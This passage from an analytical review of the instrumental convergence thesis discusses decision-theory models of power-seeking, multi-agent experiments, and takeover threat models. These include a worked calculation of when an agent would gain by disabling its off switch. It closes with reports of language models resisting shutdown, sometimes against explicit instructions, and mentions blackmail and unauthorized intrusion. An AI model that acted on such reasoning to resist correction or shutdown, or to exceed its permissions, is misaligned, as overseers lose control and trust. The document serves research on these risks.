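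This could happen because AI abilities are uneven. A model may excel at tasks with a checkable result, such as breaking into a computer, but be poor at judging whether a break-in would advance a larger plan. Taylor therefore expects this danger to arrive before the danger from systems that seek power rationally. He recommends more work on limiting AI systems' options, as well as on their goals.

The post supports this with three scenarios and no measurements, but a small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a robot trains on tasks of which 30% involve a locked door. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, and picking up the keys first reduces the reward by 0.05. Compared with never taking the keys, always taking them raises the average reward per task by 0.25, and taking them only when there is a locked door raises it by 0.285. Training therefore pushes strongly toward taking keys and only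 weakly, by a further 0.035, toward checking whether they are needed. If training stops before the robot learns to check, it will take keys in a building with no locked doors.

A habit like this would make some of the thesis's predictions fail. An agent that wants power for a purpose should stop once more power no longer helps, so developers could hope to restrain it with a modest goal, a short deadline or a large penalty for acquiring resources. None of these would reliably stop the robot with the keys, because it doesn't weigh benefits against drawbacks. But its behaviour depends on what its training happened to reward. If the penalty for taking the keys had been 0.4 in training, always taking them would have lost 0.1 per task, and the robot might have learned to leave them alone even in front of a locked door.

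## Would an agent with unknown desires be biased toward power?

An agent with unknown desires would tend to choose options that leave it more choices later. Whether this amounts to a bias toward power depends on what counts as a different outcome and on how much power the agent could gain. Gallow and Tarsney give the fullest answers in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Neither considers training, so their agent has no learned habits like the robot's habit of taking keys it doesn't need. They assume only that the agent always picks the option with the highest expected utility, and ask what it would probably do when nobody knows what it wants.

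### How Gallow draws desires at random

Bostrom's thesis includes a claim about what would be useful to agents and a claim about what they will pursue. Thorstad credits Gallow with helping to separate the two, and Gallow examines the second. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent would have desires, and that unless someone designed those desires carefully, we should treat them as a random sample of all possible desires.

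In this model, a world is a complete way things could turn out, and the agent's desires give each world a number for how well it satisfies them. Gallow counts desires as randomly sampled if they meet three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- Each world's number is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount.
- Knowing the numbers for some worlds says nothing about the numbers for others.

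For some results he also assumes that all the numbers come from the same normal distribution, or bell curve.

How much detail a world includes matters a great deal. In what Gallow calls a small world decision, two different acts could lead to the same world. In a grand world decision, each world records which act the agent chose, so the agent can also have desires about how it achieves an outcome. Gallow thinks real agents face grand world decisions. Suppose an agent mainly wants to calculate digits of π and could take a break to gather resources. He argues that we shouldn't rule out in advance that it would rather not be interrupted.

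### A single choice

If the agent has only two options, random desires don't favour either of them. Any set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which a world valued 3 above the average is instead valued 3 below it, and this reverses the agent's preference. Gallow proves the result for any two acts with different expected consequences (proposition 3). An agent that makes a single choice between defending itself and letting someone destroy it is therefore equally likely to do either.

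With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose button A leads to one world for certain, button B to either of two worlds with equal probability, and button C to any of four with equal probability. The expected utility of C is an average of four random numbers, so it is usually close to the middle. The utility of A is a single random number, so it is more likely to be far from the middle. This makes A more likely than B or C to be the best of the three options, and also more likely to be the worst.

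To measure how little an act leaves to chance, Gallow squares the probability of each world the act could lead to, adds the squares and takes the square root of the sum. If desires are sampled from a normal distribution, the spread of the act's expected utility is proportional to this number.

| Button | Possible worlds | Gallow's measure | Chance that it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 38% |
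| B | 2 | 0.71 | 33% |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 29% |

Gallow gives the same three percentages for an illustration with three bell curves of different widths. In proposition 4, he states that when desires are sampled from a normal distribution, the probability of choosing an act always increases as the act leaves less to chance.

If an act spreads its probability over a huge number of worlds, its expected utility will be almost exactly average, so it will be best only when every alternative is below average. With *n* acts, this happens with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Gallow proves that no act in a grand world decision can have a lower probability of being best (proposition 5). This minimum is 25% for three acts but only about 0.2% for ten, so the bias against a very unpredictable act can be strong when there are many alternatives.

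Gallow sees no reason to think that this bias favours the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, and keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may make the future less predictable than destroying that agent would. He also warns that one choice can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

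The size of the bias depends on each world's number being independent of the others. Suppose the four worlds that C could lead to differ only in which way a leaf falls, and the agent doesn't care about leaves. All four then have the same number, so averaging them changes nothing. If the same is true of B's two worlds, each button is best a third of the time. So the bias toward predictable acts depends partly on how finely the modeller divides the world, much as the counts of reward functions do.

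### Choices that lead to further choices

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of decisions. A resolute agent chooses the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do later and takes the best first step given that prediction. Ulysses, for example, expected to abandon his plan when he heard the sirens, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast, a precaution a resolute agent wouldn't need.

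Resolute and sophisticated agents are both biased toward keeping choices open. In Gallow's example *Take or Wait?*, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent has to take the last one if it gets that far. There are ten plans, one for each prize, and with normally sampled desires each has a 10% chance of being the best. Nine of the plans begin with waiting, so a resolute agent waits on the first day 90% of the time. A sophisticated agent does the same, because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine.

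A similar calculation supports the claim that agents will try to preserve their goals. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will lead it to choose *a*. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, it never does better by changing its desires. Half the time it prefers *a* and is indifferent between keeping and changing them, and half the time it prefers *b* and keeps them. If it flips a coin when indifferent, it keeps its desires 75% of the time.

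Gallow shows that the bias remains if the agent might also care whether its desires change. The agent then compares three worlds: one where it keeps its desires and gets *a*, one where it keeps them and gets *b*, and one where it changes them and gets *a*. With normally sampled desires, each world is best a third of the time, so the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but it has exceptions. For example, suppose an agent's only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press the right button instead, and pressing the right button restores the original goal. The agent can't press the left button even once without changing its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects goal preservation altogether,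 arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Russian roulette

A bias toward having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow describes an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. When its desires are sampled from a normal distribution, the agent plays the first round 50% of the time if only one round is available, 64% if there are two and about 75% if there are ten. The probability rises because, with more than one round available, most of the agent's possible plans involve playing at least once.

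The result depends on the safe option ending the game. Suppose instead that the agent can choose among 100 futures if it survives, whether it played or not. It then takes the safe option roughly three quarters of the time, because dying would take away that choice. Death usually leaves fewer choices than safety does, so this version seems closer to most real decisions about survival.

Gallow begins by claiming that we shouldn't give better than even odds to choices that promote the agent's survival. He ends with the weaker claim that for most items on Bostrom's list, there are decisions in which the agent is no more likely than not to pursue them. The roulette example supports only the weaker claim. That claim doesn't contradict Bostrom, who spoke of a wide range of situations, not every situation. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might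 face, so we can't tell from his results how common the exceptions are.

### A world the agent can edit

Jeremy Gillen, commenting on a draft of Gallow's paper, objects that none of its models include actions like gaining resources or improving technology (*All of Jeremy Gillen's Comments + Replies*). Gillen proposes a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can edit over a million steps. Early on, the agent can also gather resources, develop technology or improve its mind, which lets it make larger or better-chosen edits later. Gillen expects that starting this way would be better under the great majority of random utility functions.

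Proposition 3 doesn't rule this out. Under it, a particular list of a million small edits is as likely to beat a particular list that begins with better technology as to lose to it. But nearly all of the best lists could still begin with better technology, just as nine of the ten plans for the prizes begin with waiting. Gillen suggests defining convergence by the agent's first action instead of its whole plan.

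Gallow replied that two biases would compete in this world. More plans might begin with a step that opens up later choices, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. Gillen answered that both biases would disappear if the world were fully predictable and the agent had the same number of actions with or without the technology. The advantage of larger edits would remain, though Gillen added that this depends "a little" on the distribution over desires.

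The answer can depend entirely on the distribution of desires the agent might have. Suppose the world is a single number, starting at 0, and the agent has ten steps. At each step it changes the number by one of 21 amounts, from −1 to 1 in increments of 0.1. At the first step only, it can improve its tools instead, and each later change is then a whole number from −10 to 10.

| What the agent wants | Chance that improving its tools is the best first step |
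|---|---|
| A final number as close as possible to a target, drawn at random from the whole numbers between −100 and 100 | 90%, and tied for best in the other 10% |
| Its favourite history, where each possible history has its own independent value | 4.5% |

Better tools let the agent move the number by up to 90 in either direction, instead of 10, which helps greatly if it has a target. But if it values every history independently, as in Gallow's model, the size of the edits makes no difference. Each of its 22 possible first steps begins the same number of histories, so each has a 1 in 22 chance of being best.

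Gillen's kind of desire seems more realistic, because people and machines with goals usually value similar results similarly. But it is an assumption about what the agent wants. The agent in this example improves its tools because it cares about the final state of the world and its tools let it move that state further, not because of rationality alone.

### Tarsney's definition of convergence

Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about the agent's desires, but uses a different idea of an outcome. The agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and a position's power depends on which lotteries are available from it. Several branches of the tree can end in the same outcome, so the agent doesn't necessarily care how it got there.

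The agent's utility function is random in the sense that it meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives a utility function that is just as likely. Turner's orbits use the same kind of symmetry.
- Every range of possible utility functions has some probability.
- There is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally.

Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities to be independent, so learning that one outcome is excellent could make it likely that all the others are terrible.

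A ranking of positions represents a weakly convergent goal if a random agent choosing between two positions is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. The goal is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. An agent that is indifferent between two positions chooses at random.

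### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney tests four ways of ranking positions by the lotteries they offer:

| Ranking | A position gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | The other's lotteries all lie inside its own set, away from the edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It would meet the condition for inclusion after some outcomes in the other's lotteries swapped places | Weak |
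| Permuted interiority | It would meet the condition for interiority after such a swap | Strict |

Inclusion is strictly convergent because additional lotteries can only help (proposition 1). Suppose the robot at the desk can switch itself off, or stay on and choose whether to do nothing, go to the club or go to the library. If switching off has the same outcome as doing nothing, staying on offers that outcome and two others. If there are no ties, the robot prefers the club or the library two thirds of the time, and then it stays on. Otherwise it is indifferent between staying on and switching off, and stays on half the time, so overall it stays on five times in six.

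Interiority is more demanding because, whatever the agent wants, it must be able to improve on every lottery in the other position (proposition 2). Suppose there are three outcomes. A poor agent can give any one of them a 50% chance, with 25% for each of the others. A rich agent can give any one of them an 80% chance, with 10% for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes would prefer the rich agent's options.

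The agent would also take risks to become rich. If its utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, being poor is worth 0.625 and being rich is worth 0.85. It should therefore try to become rich even if failure brings its worst outcome, as long as the chance of failure is below about 26%.

The permuted rankings ignore which outcomes an agent can affect and consider only how wide its control is. In Tarsney's terms, a position with more power in this sense has a set of lotteries with greater measure. This allows more comparisons but weakens the prediction (proposition 3). In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives fixed chances of three outcomes, and going down gives a choice between two lotteries:

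| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, choice A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, choice B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If outcomes 1 and 2 swapped places, the lottery for going up would be identical to choice A, so going down gives more power according to permuted inclusion. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely. Having two choices below instead of one doesn't make the agent more likely to go down. Permuted interiority rules out cases like this by requiring the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction.

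### Survival, information and resources

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without costs, it is obviously valuable, but even birthday candles would be valuable if they had no costs. Tarsney replies that his results aren't trivial, because they also show when an agent would accept costs and risks to gain power. His results also seem to cover several subgoals that Bostrom and others considered convergent.

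One of these is survival. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. Tarsney suggests that, with some idealisation, the agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing. Survival then gives at least as much power by inclusion, and usually more by interiority as well.

The two models differ most clearly here. Gallow treats a world in which the robot is off as different from one in which it is on and does nothing, and the robot might prefer either. The robot at the desk therefore has four worlds to compare. With normally sampled desires, it switches itself off 25% of the time, compared with about 17% in Tarsney's model. Both models predict that it will probably stay on, but Gallow's also allows it to have a positive desire to be off. If the robot could do only one thing while on, then in Gallow's model it would be equally likely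 to stay on or switch itself off.

Free information can't reduce an agent's power in Tarsney's framework either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This casts doubt on Gallow's suggestion that improving one's mind leaves more to chance. An agent that looks at a coin before betting on it can't predict which bet it will make, but it can predict that it will win. Resources such as money and energy, however, increase power by interiority only if they help the agent whatever its goal is, which Tarsney admits is a considerable idealisation.

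### Why no ranking covers every choice

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither inclusion nor interiority ranks the options. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and be both weakly convergent and, wherever it puts one position above another, strictly convergent (proposition 5).

The proof compares the power to avoid an outcome with the power to promote one. With four possible outcomes, a "veto" lets the agent eliminate one and leaves each of the others with a chance of 1/3. A "boost" lets it raise one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. What an agent would choose depends on what its utility function is like:

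| The agent's utilities | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, three worth 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please mostly wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Tarsney's three conditions don't determine which kind is more common. They allow almost all the probability to fall on utility functions close to either row, so a random agent could be nearly certain to choose the veto or nearly certain to choose the boost.

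Averaging the highest probability the agent can give to each group of outcomes doesn't solve the problem. This average is about 0.65 for both the veto and the boost, but agents will favour one of the two under almost any distribution of goals that leans toward one row of the table.

Predicting the choice therefore requires some information about where the agent's utilities come from. Gallow's model supplies more of it by assuming that the utilities are independent, and sometimes that they are normally distributed. This lets him assign probabilities to choices that Tarsney's rankings leave open, but those probabilities are only as reliable as the assumptions.

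### When almost everything is within reach

Gaps in the ranking matter less if an agent could obtain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

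An agent will still weigh the benefits of power against the risks of seeking it. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99 to it and a failed attempt is worth 0. If its ordinary prospects are worth 0.1, it should make the attempt whenever the chance of success is above about 10%. If they are worth 0.7, the chance must be above about 71%. This is why Tarsney thinks convergence is a better guide where near-absolute power is attainable than in today's world, where even the most powerful people can't hope to get it and seeking power often means giving up a quiet life.

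An agent might also be intrinsically averse to seeking power, even when power would be useful. Tarsney accepts that such aversions would prevent any goal from being absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it seems as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so he thinks the weaker forms of convergence might survive. Gallow's grand worlds already include such preferences, and the bias toward having more choices remains.

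Gallow and Tarsney disagree about how much such a bias matters. Gallow concludes that the biases he finds don't on their own make catastrophe the default outcome. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. They agree that we can't learn from either model what real AI systems will want. Gallow calls for empirical work on which desires, if any, such systems are likely to have, and Tarsney allows that their values could predictably make them disinclined to seek power.

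## Does keeping one's own options open mean taking them from others?

Keeping one's own options open can take them from others, but the theorems don't imply that it must. They describe a world where only one agent makes plans and other people are part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, so they measure only that agent's options.

Suppose two people share an office with a thermostat that has three settings, and each person's value for each setting is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The person who controls the thermostat gets 0.75 on average and the other gets 0.5, so each would gain by taking control at the other's expense. If each has their own heater with three settings, both average 0.75. They also both average 0.75 with the shared thermostat if they value its settings identically. In all three cases, a person considered alone does better with three settings than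 with one. We therefore can't use a theorem about one agent to determine whether two agents will come into conflict.

### Avoiding shutdown and seeking control

Thorstad calls one form of this gap "premise shifting". The argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek things like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues' theorems instead support what Thorstad calls Shutdown Avoidance, the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity will probably resist being turned off. Shutdown Avoidance is a good answer to the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous agent, but it assumes that the agent is dangerous, which Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to establish.

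Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad considers two ways to support this conjecture. One is to argue that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and needs to stop people from using those resources to close its options off. He replies that an agent could value open options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe, just as most people lock their doors but wouldn't imprison the whole neighbourhood to prevent burglary.

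The other argument is that agents with more POWER are, by definition, better placed to achieve their goals, so we should expect them to seek it. Thorstad answers that the same is true of an agent that wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He is right that the theorems don't distinguish these agents from dangerous ones. But a harmless-sounding goal offers only limited reassurance, because an agent that wanted to save the whales might take control of the world's fishing fleets to do it.

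A separate argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will soon deploy misaligned agents, whose goals differ from what people want, and that such agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad objects that an agent that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument therefore requires a more severe misalignment, and he describes two kinds. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent considers human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm.

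Suppose an agent counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 100 and values each extra factory at 1. It won't disempower people to gain 50 factories, but it will to gain 1,000. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, because it may give at least some weight to the welfare of people in other states. As in the factory example, a modest weight may be enough when there is little to gain, but an agent with much more to gain would need a larger one.

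Even an agent that seized many resources might not disempower humanity permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step toward such an outcome needs its own evidence. Disempowerment would be permanent only if people lost both meaningful influence over the future and every realistic way of regaining it.

### Power to act and power over people

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power-over can be legitimate, like that of a basketball coach whose team agrees to the training. Bales calls illegitimate power-over domination, and one party's domination always disempowers another.

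One agent can gain power-to, the ability to do things, without others losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and then be able to do more, but the patients can do more too. Since the instrumental convergence thesis is about power-to, "agents will seek power" doesn't by itself imply "people will lose it".

Bales describes several indirect ways an agent seeking power could take options from others. The agent may get resources by stealing them or by using up the supplies that are easiest to reach. It may also use its power to change the world in ways that make it harder for people to live in. Finally, it could increase its power to pursue its own goals by gaining power over people, either to make them work for it or to stop them from threatening what it has.

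The two kinds of power are hard to separate when an agent has enough of either. An agent with absolute power in Tarsney's sense can bring about any outcome, so two independent agents can't both have it. If one can guarantee that a forest stays standing, the other can't guarantee that it comes down. If one can give any outcome a 99% chance whatever the other does, the other can guarantee at most a 1% chance of anything incompatible. Tarsney's convergence results are most predictive when an agent has this kind of power, which agents can't share unless they act together. An agent that held it might leave people alone, but they would have only as much freedom as it chose to allow.

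### Two agents on a grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, tested how two agents affect each other's POWER. One agent, H, represents a human, and the other, A, represents a powerful AI that learns much faster. The experiments have four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent.
2. Train H to follow the best policy for its own rewards while A moves at random.
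3. Freeze H's policy and train A to follow the best policy for its own rewards, given what H does.
4. Calculate how well each agent does from every starting position, and average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

With the same kind of corrections as in the single-agent definition, these averages are the two agents' POWER. H keeps the policy it learned before A could plan, so its POWER reflects how well a person would do in a world that a much faster learner has adapted to. If each agent instead responded optimally to the other, POWER might not have a single value, because that problem can have more than one solution.

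The first grid was 3×3, and the agents could stand in the same cell. When their rewards were identical, they had equal POWER in each of the 81 combinations of positions. H had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and A was in the centre (0.921) than when they swapped places (0.914), because A could pursue their shared goal more effectively from the centre.

When the rewards were independent, positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. H had more POWER when A was in a corner with few options, while A's POWER hardly depended on where H was. Harris and Suo then mixed the two cases, giving the agents identical rewards with some probability and independent rewards otherwise. That probability is also the correlation between their rewards:

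| Correlation of rewards | Correlation of POWER |
|---|---|
| 0 | about −0.5 |
| about 0.2 | about 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

The agents' goals therefore had to be somewhat similar before the conflict between their positions disappeared, though the figure of 0.2 depends on this way of mixing rewards. A correlation of −0.5 also allows many exceptions, since it accounts for only a quarter of the variation in either agent's POWER.

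Harris and Suo next used a maze with 31 cells and kept the rewards independent. They compared agents that could pass through each other with agents that couldn't occupy the same cell:

| Discount rate | POWER correlation, sharing cells allowed | POWER correlation, sharing cells forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Forbidding the agents to share cells reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents and increased it between far-sighted ones. The short-sighted agents both lost options when they stood next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted A could, from some positions, block the exit of a dead-end corridor and trap H inside. A's POWER was highest in exactly those positions, and H's was much lower when H was in the part of the corridor that A could block. As Harris and Suo raised the discount rate, signs of this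 blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

These results depend heavily on what the agents care about. Each agent gets a separate random reward for every combination of positions, so H may like a cell when A is in one corner and dislike it when A is in another. If each agent cared only about its own position, agents that could pass through each other would have no effect on one another, and the correlation would be exactly 0. The conflict in the first column of the maze results therefore comes from goals that concern the other agent. Similarly, if A didn't care where H was, it would have a reason to trap H only if H might get in its way.

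People do have goals about things they share, such as the office thermostat, so the assumption has some basis. But they rarely care about every detail of where everyone else is standing. Giving each combination its own reward probably exaggerates the conflict, much as doing so for each entry in an unread log distorted the earlier counts.

H is also unusually helpless because it never learns to respond to A, so it can't bargain or retaliate. The perfect harmony between agents with identical rewards doesn't account for mistrust. Two such agents could still guard against each other if neither knew what the other wanted. Harris and Suo think the conflict between agents with independent goals is fairly robust, but they say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study.

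### The person at the switch

Neither agent in the maze could switch the other off. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that people's ability to switch an agent off makes them an obstacle to almost any goal. If a goal takes time, people can shut the agent down or change its goal before it finishes. The agent's expected success is therefore what it would achieve without interference, minus the chance of interference times the average loss when it happens.

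This argument doesn't count goals or assume a distribution over them, so it avoids the objection that an agent isn't motivated by goals it might have had. It does depend on several conditions:

- The agent has to keep operating to achieve its goal. An agent that can delegate the task, or start a process that no longer needs it, may lose nothing by being off.
- The goal doesn't itself require people to exist and do well.
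- The agent sees no value in correction. It doesn't think people might know better what it should want, or catch mistakes it would otherwise make.
- The comparison holds fixed the resources that people supply and how much an intervention would cost the agent.

Clark admits that with these conditions attached, the claim is nearly true by definition. The harder question is how many agents would meet them.

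The condition about correction excludes many agents that are quite sure of their goals. Suppose an agent expects to ruin 20% of its tasks through errors. Overseers would fix 90% of those errors, but would also wrongly stop 5% of the tasks that were going well. The agent expects to complete 80% of its tasks without oversight and 94% with it, so it has a reason to keep its overseers. If its error rate fell below about 5%, it would do better without them. An overconfident agent could also conclude that it would do better without them.

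An agent that does see people only as a risk still has to decide how to respond. Clark lists complying, making itself indispensable, influencing people and removing them. The best option depends on the drawbacks of each. Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent, and each month there is a 1% chance that people will stop it permanently. The agent can accept this risk or try to disable its off switch at the start. The attempt has an 80% chance of working, and if it fails, the task ends.

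| Length of task | Accept the risk | Disable the switch | Disable the switch, but lose half the task's value without human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99 | 80 | 40 |
| 1 year | 89 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 years | 30 | 80 | 40 |

An agent that needs nothing from people would gain from trying to disable the switch if its task takes more than about 22 months. If losing human help would halve the task's value, the attempt is worthwhile only for tasks longer than about seven and a half years. A stronger agent, with a 99% chance of success and no need for human help, would gain from the attempt on any task longer than a month.

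Disabling one switch is still a long way from disempowering humanity. But people could still cut the electricity or build a competing system, so the agent would have a reason to prevent those things too. How far it would go depends on how hard people resisted and how much risk it was willing to accept.

### Other agents as a source of options

According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also notes that having more options than everyone else can cause resentment and competition, and that choosing among more options takes longer. If power means the ability to pursue one's own ends, he sees no reason to think that an AI's power and humanity's are zero-sum.

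This is a good reason for some agents not to kill everyone, but a weaker reason not to disempower them. A prison warden has plenty of people to interact with, but loses whatever they would do only if they were free, such as starting a business or coming up with an idea nobody asked for. An agent that benefits from such things has a reason to protect people's freedom, but it would lose much less by taking that freedom away if it could do all of these things better itself.

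Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that an instrumental goal includes an implicit condition that pursuing it shouldn't make the agent's other instrumental goals much harder. Someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if they first have to go out for cocoa powder, they do care whether the oven melts while they are getting it, because they still need it for the cake.

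A chef whose final goal is the restaurant's success doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow or what the other chefs will need. The chef therefore has a reason to leave clean plates and counter space, and to put the eggs where the others can find them. Plates and counter space are convergent resources because they are useful for almost any dish, but here that usefulness is a reason to share them rather than hoard them.

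A commenter on the post objected that the chefs cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that such a chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another city. They hope the same conditions would appear in the instrumental goals of many agents with different final goals. An agent that respected those conditions everywhere would then stay out of most other agents' way. They suggest building an AI with only instrumental goals of this kind and no final goal.

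The commenter predicted that such an agent would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The reply was that the agent would do so only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave the machines available to others.

The cake example shows why an agent should keep resources in good condition, but not why it should let others use them. A chef can keep the flour usable and still lock the pantry. Leaving it open makes sense only if what others cook serves the chef's own goal, or if the chef gets something in return. An AI that only made plans that preserved everyone's access to resources might be much safer, but its designers would have to find a way to make it do so, because we can't expect instrumental goals alone to produce this behavior.

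### When would control over people pay?

An agent's strength relative to humanity affects both its reasons to control people and its ability to do so. Bales points out that a weak system couldn't gain power over humanity, while a very strong one might have little to gain from human labour and little to fear from human resistance. The case for controlling people is strongest in between, in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone". AI systems might pass through this zone as they improve, but the zone might not exist if any system strong enough to control people would be too strong to need to.

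Being too weak to threaten an agent wouldn't make people safe, because the agent might still want the land they live on. Whether it takes from them would then depend more on how scarce resources are than on the threat people pose. The agent has little reason to take from people if it can easily get what it needs elsewhere, but if the easiest supplies to get are the ones people depend on, it could deprive them without any interest in controlling them.

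For an agent in the Goldilocks zone, force also has to be better than trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model treats people's responses as predictable, whereas Bales considers people who can plan. They could retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled, or ally with some advanced systems against others, making force riskier even if those systems were less capable than the attacker. Peaceful trade could still reduce people's influence, as critics of some international trade institutions argue, but showing that it would severely disempower them would take a more complicated argument.

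The scope of the agent's goals also matters. A system that has one minute to advise someone on a stock trade gains nothing from taking over the world, but one that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, might benefit from almost any increase in control and treat even minor interference as a loss. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have goals this broad. A group of systems with narrow goals might still agree to seize control together, if doing so became easy enough, and then use that control to achieve all of their goals.

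## What have tests of AI systems found?

Language models have evaded shutdown, blackmailed a fictional supervisor and broken into a real company's systems without anyone telling them to. In several of these cases, the model expected its action to help with its task. But most of the evidence comes from models with one kind of task, in situations where the behaviour seemed useful. It therefore shows that models sometimes take the steps the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but usually can't show that they do so for the reason the thesis gives.

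### What would count as evidence?

The thesis predicts that agents with different final goals will pursue the same subgoal because it helps them reach those goals. A good test would therefore give a model several unrelated tasks, leave the subgoal out of the instructions, and include cases where the subgoal is useless.

For example, researchers could ask a model to repair a program, sort records or write a report, and each time leave an administrator's password where the model will find it. The password would help with the task in half of the runs. If the model takes the password in 60% of those runs and 5% of the others on all three tasks, it is probably doing so because the password is useful. If the figures are 60% and 55%, usefulness explains very little of the behavior.

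Other explanations of the same behaviour predict that it will respond to different changes:

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model reasons about what helps its goal | Making the subgoal useless |
| It imitates stories or plays a role | Making the scene less like a familiar story |
| It seeks reward | Changing what it believes the grader rewards |
| It misunderstands what people want | Giving clearer instructions |
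| It learned a habit in training | Further training |

These explanations can be true together. For instance, a model might learn to pursue a high score and then work out that a password would help it get one.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, ran the best-known test of whether models resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls it the most comprehensive assessment so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve, and the models had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message warning that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and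 xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Nobody had told the models to stay on, but they all had the same task, and shutdown would have interrupted it. Thorstad finds the result unsurprising because the models had no indication that shutdown would do anything other than interrupt the task.

The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its current task, it still resisted 67% of the time. When they said that shutdown should take priority over any other instruction, it resisted 2% of the time.

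Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigates the cause in the same environment by analysing the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concludes that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when the researchers made clear that complying with shutdown came first.

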